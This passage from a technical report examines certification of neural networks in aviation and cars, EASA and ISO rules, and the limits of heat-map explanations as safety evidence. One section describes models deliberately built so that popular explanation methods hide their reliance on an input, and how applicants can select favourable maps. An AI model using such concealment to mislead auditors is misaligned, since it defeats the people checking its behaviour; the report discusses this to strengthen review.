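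SRM-02 requires applicants who need the extra layer of protection to provide one. A monitor could check the network's output and, if something is wrong, disable the network and hand over to a conventional backup. In some cases, the user could switch the function off. EASA may also require the protection to be independent of the network. Bloomfield and Rushby's guard works in much the same way, but they would design the system around it from the start, while EASA adds the extra layer where explanation and learning assurance fall short. EASA does not let applicants use this layer to make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

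Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, show how strong such protection can be in a favourable case. They work with two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs or descents. For each system, a large table gives the correct advice at every point on a fixed grid of conditions, such as the other aircraft's range and bearing. They train a network to reproduce the table in much less memory, compare the two at every grid point, and store the correct advice for the points the network gets wrong in a small lookup table. The system checks this lookup table first and uses the network only when it finds no entry.

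The best networks get at least 97% of the original table right, and the lookup table corrects the rest. The combined system gives the correct advice at every grid point. It takes up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for turns, and more than ten times less for climbs and descents. Because the original table is the requirement, Christensen and colleagues can show that the system meets it by checking every entry, without explaining any of the networks' weights.

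The guarantee does not automatically cover conditions between the grid points. The method also needs a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for camera images of runways. Christensen and colleagues add that the tables for the full collision-avoidance systems are up to ten thousand times larger than the ones they compressed.

### The assurance levels that EASA excludes

For now, EASA accepts networks trained on labelled examples only at levels C and D, and models that learn from unlabelled data only at level D. EASA says it excludes levels A and B because there is little operational experience with its guidance and because it does not yet have means of compliance for some of the harder objectives. It plans to revisit the limit as experience grows.

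EASA also rules out reducing the assurance level for items within a learned component, so the usual allowance for outside protection does not apply. Under Issue 02, an applicant could not put a guard around a level A network and then treat it as level C. The guard may still make the aircraft safer, but the network would remain excluded. This probably affects collision avoidance too, since Christensen and colleagues note that wrong advice could be catastrophic.

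### What has changed since Issue 02

EASA began to turn the Concept Paper into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) describes the NPA as covering detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with means of compliance and guidance. EASA drafted them in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The consultation ran for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

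The proposal keeps explainability as a requirement. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* reports that the requirement includes operational explainability, which is meant for users. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it classifies systems by their level of authority, then adjusts assurance requirements according to each system's effect on safety. Both ideas were already in Issue 02.

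NPA 2025-07 is a general framework, and a second NPA will connect it to the rules for each area of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date. EASA (2026) did not include the second NPA when it listed its recent AI publications for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the current phase of guidance and rulemaking continuing into 2027.

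EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which can operate without a person present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August, but EASA still listed it as proposed in early December. Issue 02 therefore remains the latest final version for applicants, and Proposed Issue 03 is a sign of where EASA is heading.

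The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), which covers the opening chapters, reports that EASA keeps the division between development and operational explainability but now calls the declared operating conditions a "proxy" for traceability. It also reports that an applicant could lower the required assurance level by one step if the system clearly made operations safer overall. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic kinds of failure, and one of its boards would judge each case. An applicant should check both points in EASA's text before relying on them, especially the second, since Issue 02 allows no reduction.

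The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE formed their joint committee in 2019, and they list only two publications by August 2025: the 2021 statement of concerns and a December 2024 taxonomy. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites the standard as a draft in open consultation in 2025. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but slides from that month by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, give the end of the year. Christensen and colleagues still called it "forthcoming" in August, using its older number, AS6983.

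The delay also affects EASA, which plans to use progress on the standard to complete its own means of compliance. The draft covers only levels C and D, so publishing it would not by itself allow neural networks at levels A and B.

Christensen and colleagues note that the FAA has also issued initial guidance. The FAA has told industry which properties it wants evidence for. These overlap with EASA's objectives on confidence and unintended behaviour but do not include explanation, so an applicant seeking approval from both authorities would prepare the material for EXP-01 to EXP-03 mainly for EASA. The FAA also defines "unintended behaviour" more narrowly than EASA does, so evidence prepared for the FAA may not be enough for EASA.

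### What replaces the link from requirement to weight

EASA still expects a requirements-based approach for the system as a whole but accepts that the learned parts of the design need different methods. In its September 2026 paper, EASA says the behaviour of such systems may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". It suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants in early discussions, including how they chose the data and how they verified the model. Explanations come up only in a question about the role of the human user.

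Set against the five uses of traceability, the explainability objectives in Issue 02 provide the following:

| Use of traceability | Nearest explainability objective | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every requirement is implemented | EXP-02: stronger input-output link | Which part of the network implements the requirement |
| Nothing lacks a requirement | EXP-02: absence of unintended behaviours | How much of the network the explanation must cover |
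| Tests are sufficient | None; EASA relies on learning assurance | Whether the tests exercise everything the network has learned |
| Where a fault or change has its effect | EXP-09: recorded inputs and outputs | Which weights caused a fault, and what retraining will change |
| Independent review | EXP-01 to EXP-03: documented needs and methods | How a reviewer can tell that an explanation is faithful |

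An applicant can meet these objectives without linking any weight to a requirement. An applicant who had such a link, even for one function, could offer it under EXP-03 as an explanation of the whole model, because EASA does not restrict applicants to the methods it lists. EASA has not said how much testing or other evidence such a link could replace.

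## What automotive standards ask explanations to show

Road-vehicle standards require less of explanations than EASA does. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the main standard for AI in cars, developers must analyse how and why the AI could fail, but explaining the network's inner workings is optional. The standard traces safety requirements to data, but not to the network's weights.

### Three standards for one car

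ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by faults, such as a short circuit or a coding mistake. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. D is the strictest level, whereas in aviation A is the strictest. Hazards below A are labelled QM, for quality management.

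Under ISO 26262, developers break down the safety requirements for a vehicle function and allocate them to parts of the system. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) gives an example of keeping these requirements traceable. It models a street scene in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and bases the safety analysis and requirements on that model.

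ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian in low sun even though the camera is working and the code contains no mistakes. In the standard's terms, the detector has a functional insufficiency and the low sun is a triggering condition.

A hazard that rates low under ISO 26262 can still need further risk assessment under ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that lets its driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. While on an ordinary road beside a motorway, the car mistakenly detects that it is on the motorway and offers hands-off driving. Under ISO 26262 the hazard rates only QM, because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 requires a further risk assessment, because the scenario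 could cause severe injuries and the driver may not always be able to prevent them.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that a trained network falls under ISO/PAS 8800, but conventional code that prepares its inputs stays under ISO 26262, even if both belong to the same AI system. A reviewer can therefore still ask for ordinary trace links for the code around a network.

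### Explainability as a property, an analysis and a test

ISO considers AI too varied and too fast-moving for detailed requirements on products or processes, so developers have to build an assurance argument for each project. This leaves them considerable freedom in choosing the evidence.

Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 lists explainability as a safety-related property, as Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) note in *Output Type Before Quality*. But ISO marks the annex as informative, so it offers advice and sets no requirements. Developers are supposed to consider such properties when they derive safety requirements for an AI system. If they write a requirement for explainability, they have to meet it like any other.

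Developers may well not write a requirement for explanation. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues derive nine requirements for a module that checks whether a car is inside its operational design domain (ODD). They start from robustness, reliability and fairness and add the results of a safety analysis, but none of the nine requirements mentions explanation. One requires at least 99% correct classifications in normal conditions, and another requires the car to alert the driver and slow down when the module's confidence falls below 0.80.

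Explanation could also help with the safety analysis, where ISO/PAS 8800 is stricter. Clause 13 requires developers to identify the AI system's errors, faults and functional insufficiencies, but it does not prescribe an explanation method. A developer could find that low sun causes missed pedestrians by varying the light in a simulator, without looking inside the network.

Finally, Skoglund and colleagues list explanation among seven example methods for testing AI systems, alongside statistical testing and deliberately disturbing the inputs. In their own case, a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery, they choose to disturb the sensor readings.

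### Whether a ranked list can show a cause

Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that the required safety analysis rules out some of the most popular explanation methods. ISO/PAS 8800 describes failure as a chain in which a triggering condition exposes a weakness, the model makes an error, and the error spreads through the system. SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method, produces a ranked list of inputs. The list doesn't show what causes what, so it cannot represent this chain even if every score is right.

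To make the argument systematic, Priyadershi and colleagues turn clauses from four safety documents into 19 criteria. They then score six kinds of explanation method, giving 2 points if a method's type of output can satisfy a criterion, 1 if it partly can and 0 if it cannot. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8. A structural causal model, which is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, scores 8. The best non-causal method scores 3, which gives a gap of

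(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

Causal methods also lead by 50% in data management and incident investigation, but they have no lead in the other four stages of development and use, including verification.

Priyadershi and colleagues assigned these scores themselves, and the scores depend on how one reads the standards. They take "cause" to mean something that changes the result when an engineer intervenes on it, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less.

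An explanation method can produce the type of output a standard asks for and still give wrong answers. Priyadershi and colleagues tested a driving model on 1,996 real clips with seven kinds of disturbance, including fog, darkness and motion blur. At their main statistical setting, their causal graph connected only three of the seven to changes in the car's planned path, while a plain comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips found an effect for all seven. When they tried to infer the cause of a failure from the system's signals, they were right 30.4% of the time. Always guessing the most common cause would have been right 30.8% of the time.

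A certifier should therefore ask first whether this kind of explanation could answer the question, and then whether this one is correct. Even a correct graph of this sort would not restore code-level traceability, because it links driving conditions to driving behaviour and leaves out the weights.

### Trace links that end at the data

According to Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 strongly emphasizes a two-way link between each AI safety requirement and the matching dataset requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a general shift of attention "from the implementation to the data and tooling".

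*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine safety properties of a dataset, including completeness, independence and traceability. Reviewers check that each dataset requirement traces up to a requirement on the AI system. One example requirement is that labelled pedestrians be no more than 70% hidden, so a sample with 70.0% hidden passes and one with 70.1% fails.

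This boundary test checks only the labels on some images, unlike a boundary test of ordinary code, which runs the code. This test cannot show what a network learned from the images. A dataset that meets this requirement also contains no evidence about pedestrians who are almost completely hidden.

The chain also has a gap at the top. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It adds that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in some conditions. No explanation of a network can fill this gap, because the tolerable number of missed pedestrians is not a property of the network.

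### A pedestrian detector, from requirement to test

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of an emergency braking system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects images that look unlike the training data, to prevent needless braking.

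The table below paraphrases some of SMIRK's requirements as a chain. The last two columns add where an explanation could be used and what it would have to show.

| Link | SMIRK's entry | Where explanation could enter | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle requirement | Brake if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian | Nowhere, because people decide what the car should do | |
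| Detector requirement | Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | Safety analysis | Which conditions cause misses, confirmed by changing them one at a time |
| Data requirements | Include every type of pedestrian in the ODD, distances from 10 to 100 metres and partly hidden people, all correctly labelled | Choice of further data | That a gap in the data causes the misses, and that filling it reduces them |
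| Verification evidence | Results on images kept for an independent test, then tests of the whole braking system | Review of the results | That the detector responds to the person, and not to something that merely accompanies people in these images |

SMIRK's developers use a matrix to link detector requirements to data requirements. They link the target of 93% accuracy within 80 metres to five data requirements, including those on distance and partly hidden people, but link the 7% limit on misses to only one, on types of pedestrian. A reviewer could reasonably ask why the limit on misses is not also linked to the requirement on partly hidden people. This is independent review, the fifth use of traceability, and it needs no access to the network.

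The matrix is not enough to answer the question in the table's last row. SMIRK's developers generated their images of people from eight simulated figures, each placed in 616 scenarios, for 4,928 scenarios in all. They divided the data into sets for development, internal testing and verification. A network that had learned to recognise the clothes of these eight figures could do well on all three sets but miss a person wearing something different, such as a raincoat.

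A heat map that highlights the jacket would not tell an engineer whether the detector uses the shape of the body or the pattern of the cloth. The map would look sensible in either case, because the jacket is on a pedestrian. The engineer could test this by changing the clothes while keeping the shape, then doing the reverse. If an account of the detector's internals correctly predicted the results, that would be good evidence for the account. But the engineer could also run the experiment without one, and add more clothes to the training data if the detector failed.

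SMIRK's safety case does not explain its neural network. Its developers followed AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine-learning safety cases, which does not call for an explanation. It calls for 34 items of documentation and evidence, including data requirements, test results and a log of erroneous behaviour. The developers gave interpretability only medium priority, behind reliability. They consider their evidence sufficient but insist that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their work shows that a developer can complete a safety case by a recognised method without explaining the network, but not that an authority would accept the same evidence for a car on the road.

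### Related documents and coming editions

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers all industries. It includes transparency and explainability among the properties and risk factors to consider, but doesn't prescribe a single method. It also sorts AI technologies into classes. Existing safety standards are enough for those in Class I, so a car maker could use ISO 26262 alone. Annex B of ISO/TS 5083, the specification on automated driving systems, applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800.

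The most detailed treatment of explanation is in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (TS 6254, 2025), which is not specific to vehicles. It sets out what developers, auditors, regulators and others may want from an explanation at each stage of a system's life, and which methods could provide it. It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, so an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be no use to a driver. It also covers how to evaluate explanations and has an annex on their limitations. A developer could use the document as a list of options when writing an explainability requirement, but would still have to decide which explanation the safety case needs.

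UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. It does not prescribe a particular technology. The UN's rules for automated driving also rely on a safety case, which the approval authority examines along with the manufacturer's safety management.

ISO/PAS 8800 is still in its first edition. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a planned ISO 8800 series, one on vocabulary and one on general requirements. ISO intends later parts to refine the requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning, and these could be more specific about explanation. Work began in June 2026 on a report about applying the current edition to automotive cases, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. The next edition of ISO 26262 was still in preparation in March, according to the project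 page for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*.

### The difference from aviation

In aviation, EASA or the FAA decides whether the evidence is good enough, and EASA expects applicants to address its explainability objectives. ISO's automotive standards are voluntary, and the car maker writes the safety case. In countries that apply the UN rules, an approval authority then judges it, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 requires an analysis of failures but not an explanation of the network, so a car's safety case can in principle succeed without an explanation, as happened with the Collins Aerospace approval at aviation's level D. The two industries differ most over the most dangerous functions, because EASA does not yet accept networks at levels A and B, while ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to particular vehicle functions. A car maker could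 therefore propose a network for a function rated ASIL D, but it would have to persuade an assessor, and there is no settled rule on how much explanation is enough.

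## Checking explanations of single outputs before accepting them as evidence

An explanation of a single output can help an engineer choose the next test, but on its own it is weak evidence of how a network behaves. Even a correctly computed heat map can mislead a reader about how changing the input would affect the output, and some popular methods produce much the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. Reviewers can check for many of these problems if they have the network and not just the applicant's heat maps.

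### How the methods score an input

Most of these methods are feature attributions, which give each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output.

A gradient map scores pixel i by ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes when that pixel changes slightly. The map describes only how f behaves near one image. Several popular maps are variations on this method. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and Grad-CAM takes gradients at a late layer, which gives a coarser map.

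A gradient can be close to zero even for an important input, if the output has levelled off. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline b, often a black image, to the actual input x:

score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, fits a linear model to the results, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores. The linear model is an imitation model of the kind Rudin objects to, fitted around one input.

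SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It takes every subset J of the other inputs, measures how much the output changes when input j joins them, and averages the changes. With d inputs, the formula is

score of input j = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

where v(J) is the average output when the inputs in J keep their actual values and the rest take typical or baseline values. The number of subsets doubles with every extra input, so for images SHAP software has to approximate.

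When all three of the gear-warning neuron's conditions are true and the baseline for each is 0, adding a condition changes the output only if the other two are already present. Only the subset containing those two therefore contributes to the condition's score. Its weight is 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3, so each condition gets a score of 1/3.

The faulty neuron has a bias of −1, so it sounds the warning when any two conditions hold. If a sounding warning counts as 1 and silence as 0, each condition again gets 1/3, because the three are interchangeable and the scores must add up to 1. Both neurons also have a gradient of 1 for each input. Integrated gradients on the raw output gives 1/3 each for the correct neuron and 2/3 each for the faulty one, but the difference disappears once software rescales the scores to colours. All these scores are correct, yet a reviewer looking at them could easily approve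 the faulty neuron, which a single test with two conditions true would expose.

### A positive score for an input that lowers the output

A correct score can also point in the wrong direction. Let f(x) = x up to x = 1, and f(x) = 2 − x beyond it, so that the output rises to a peak and then falls. At x = 1.5 the output is 0.5. On the way from a baseline of 0 to 1.5, the gradient is +1 for the first two-thirds of the path and −1 for the last third, so integrated gradients gives

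1.5 × (2/3 − 1/3) = +0.5

But raising x from 1.5 to 1.6 lowers the output to 0.4. Suppose x is the brightness of a scene and f is a detector's confidence, which rises with light but falls in glare. An engineer who read +0.5 as "more light helps" would be wrong, because at this brightness more light lowers the confidence. The score correctly compares the output at 1.5 with the output at 0, but it doesn't show how the output changes near 1.5.

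Changing the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the score to −0.5. With a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the score is zero, although the output is still falling as fast as before. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives more examples of this kind, including models in which the only relevant input gets a SHAP score of zero.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. "Linear" here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

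Suppose a reviewer wants to use an input's score to decide whether the output rises or falls as that input varies within a small range around its current value. The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously through that range, and the baseline includes values outside the range. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second assumption.

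The proof works by changing the model only outside the range. In the example above, replacing the rising part of f with a constant 1 changes nothing near x = 1.5, but the score from a baseline of 0 becomes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. With suitable changes of this kind, any local behaviour can occur with any score, so the score alone contains no information about the local behaviour. For any rule that the reviewer applies to the score, the worst-case chance of being right about a rising output and the worst-case chance of being right about a falling one add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

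The same holds for deciding whether the output is sensitive to an input at all. This matters for certification because an applicant may well want to use a score near zero as evidence that a network ignores the hangar's shadow.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores are useless for every trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image tasks tested individual pixels, so the results are weaker evidence about larger regions such as a shadow.

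The theorem leaves several routes open. Attribution works for linear models, and plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes. A reviewer can also skip the scores and query the network directly. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and the reviewer wants to detect whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, n random queries succeed with a probability of at least

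1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

so five queries give 92%. For ten inputs that vary together, they calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 queries to pass 90%. The number grows exponentially, which rules out varying all the pixels of an image independently. But a reviewer can usually vary one meaningful thing at a time, such as the darkness of the shadow.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) reaches a related result for tabular data. The paper calls an explanation informative if the explanation narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs. A gradient at one point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative for simple enough models, such as functions with limited slope and curvature or shallow trees. An applicant could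 therefore make a gradient map more useful as evidence by proving a limit on how sharply the network's output changes.

### Scrambling the weights

One of the easiest tests is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and compute the heat map again. If the map barely changes, it cannot be evidence of what the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the layers of several networks, including a large image classifier, starting at the output layer and working down. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised.

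A viewer could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so their rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero. A reviewer should therefore compare maps numerically, with signs included, rather than by eye.

Judging heat maps by eye is especially risky for runways. Adebayo and colleagues found that some heat maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network. A runway consists largely of strong edges, so a map could highlight the centreline whether or not the network used it. A reviewer could run the test in minutes on Paul and colleagues' network, which has 2,290 weights and biases.

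Later work has cast doubt on using the test to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that scrambling only the top layers leaves some of the network's activity nearly unchanged, so a good map should stay somewhat similar. A method can also score well simply because its maps are noisy. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the outcome depends on the data, and that guided backpropagation passes on a specially designed task. A map is still useless as evidence about the applicant's network if it does not depend on the weights when tested on that network and the applicant's images. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

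### Deleting the important pixels and retraining

If a saliency map correctly identifies the pixels that matter, deleting them should reduce the network's accuracy. In the simple version of this test, however, accuracy may drop only because the network was not trained on images with deleted pixels.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images are unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from the large ImageNet collection with a uniform colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal images fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A network retrained on the altered images still reached 63.53%, so most of the drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

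"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests attribution methods by deleting the pixels each method ranks highest, in both training and test images, and training new networks from scratch. It covers 18 variants of these methods on three image collections, with five networks for each setting. Deleting the pixels chosen by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy no more than deleting pixels at random, and often less. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the scores from many noisy copies of an image, clearly beat random choice.

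*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that the benchmark can give a map a higher score because of its shape instead of its content. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, but a standard blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. On bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy after half of the pixels were deleted at random, but only 28% after one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Deleting a compact region removes more of the picture's useful information than deleting scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' advantage may come from this effect.

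A further problem for certifiers is that this test evaluates a retrained network, not the one that will fly. If an engineer deletes the hangar's shadow from every image and the retrained network performs well, the images must contain other usable cues, but the original network may still rely on the shadow.

### Planting a false cue

The most realistic test is to build a fault into a network and see whether people find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a visual cue (a small text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images for one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

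They compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the cue, using a similarity score that is almost 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For the tag on dog photographs, maps from the faulty networks scored between 0.71 and 0.88, but maps from sound networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on the same images. A highlighted tag was therefore little evidence that the network used it. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods.

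In a separate study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half had trained a machine-learning model before. The median ratings for the faulty classifier were:

| What participants saw | Not told about possible false cues | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
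| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It was the only method that led participants to reject the faulty classifier, and only when they knew what to look for. The other explanations made participants more cautious than predictions alone did, but not enough to reject the classifier.

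*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, using a different measure to argue that some methods may reveal unknown cues. Until someone shows this with reviewers on a perception task like the applicant's, heat maps that reveal no problems should contribute very little to EASA's goal of showing the absence of unintended behaviours. Heat maps are more useful for the goal of detecting residual bias, if someone already suspects a particular bias.

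### When methods disagree

A reviewer can also run several methods on the same output and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed less than a tenth of the top-ranked inputs in the same position.

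On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well when they scored whole patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of only 0.001. In 86% of responses in a follow-up study, participants either picked an explanation by an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. At x = 1.5 in the earlier example, the gradient is −1 and integrated gradients gives +0.5, and both are correct because they measure different things. Agreement does not prove that the explanations are right, either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control the amount of disagreement during training, so an applicant could produce agreement without making the explanations any more faithful.

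Measures of faithfulness also conflict, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes. One common measure checks that the output drops when the highlighted inputs are removed, and another checks that it doesn't drop when only those inputs are kept. Suppose an explanation of the gear warning highlights only the landing gear. The warning stops when that condition is removed, so the explanation scores perfectly on the first measure, but the warning also stops when only that condition is kept, so the explanation fails the second completely. An applicant who reports a faithfulness score therefore has to say which measure they used and why it suits the claim. Checking that the scores add up correctly doesn't test integrated gradients, because complete methods pass this check automatically, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes.

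Retraining adds another source of disagreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when a model's inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. Neighbouring pixels are usually correlated, so a ranking an applicant submits for one version of a network may not hold for the next, even if both versions perform equally well.

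### When the applicant supplies the explanation

The errors described so far were unintentional, but researchers have also deliberately built models that rely on an input while popular explanation methods show little sign of it. Günther and colleagues cite several such results, along with evidence that outsiders find it hard to audit explanations afterwards. A heat map from the applicant therefore cannot rule out that the network relies on something it should not.

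Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the provider of an explanation often has different interests from its recipient, and that post-hoc explanation methods are too ambiguous to resolve the conflict. An applicant wants approval, and can get a favourable picture without tampering with the network. With six methods, three baselines and a thousand images, there are 18,000 maps to choose from. An engineer who sincerely believes in the network may discard the odd-looking ones as noise.

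The reviewer can remove most of this freedom by choosing the images and by agreeing on the method, baseline and other settings before anyone computes a map. It is also safer for the reviewer to run the method on the exact version of the network that will go into service. These steps address selective reporting, but not a network built to mislead the method. The reviewer can guard against that by changing the suspect input and measuring what the network does.

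### Heat maps as debugging aids

Defenders of these methods mostly make modest claims for them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares explanations to scientists' idealised models, which are useful though not strictly true, provided that users know where they depart from reality. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the phenomenon a model predicts, but those hypotheses then need support from other evidence. Günther and colleagues think uninformative explanations may do little harm in debugging code, whereas in safety-critical work people expect an explanation to be reliable.

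A misleading map does less harm in debugging than in certification because the engineer tests what it suggests. If a map highlights the hangar's shadow and the engineer wrongly suspects that the network relies on it, the engineer loses only the time spent testing. A certifier who accepts a map as proof because it highlights nothing suspicious may never discover the mistake.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a debugging claim must be falsifiable, and repeats the criticism that heat maps are often only descriptions. An engineer can turn the map into a falsifiable claim by writing down a prediction, for example that removing the shadow will move the estimated distance from the centreline by more than a metre, while removing a similar patch of grass will not. The engineer should measure the size of the effect separately, because the map's scores are a poor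 guide to it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of altering those features. The correlation was below 0.3 for the size of the effect and near zero for its direction.

How the engineer removes the shadow also matters, because a black rectangle would be unlike anything in the training images. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) instead fills the region with the corresponding pixels from a matching image. Paul and colleagues' images come from a simulator, so an engineer could render the same scene with and without the hangar. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* also compares heat maps with the best trivial alternative instead of a random map. For a runway camera, that might be a map that always highlights the middle of the picture. The heat maps did badly on the paper's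 own task, detecting AI-generated images.

If the prediction holds, the experiment is the evidence, and the applicant can leave the heat map out of the safety case. The experiment tests behaviour on particular inputs, so it can show that a fault exists and what triggers it, but not which weights cause it.

### A language model's stated reasoning

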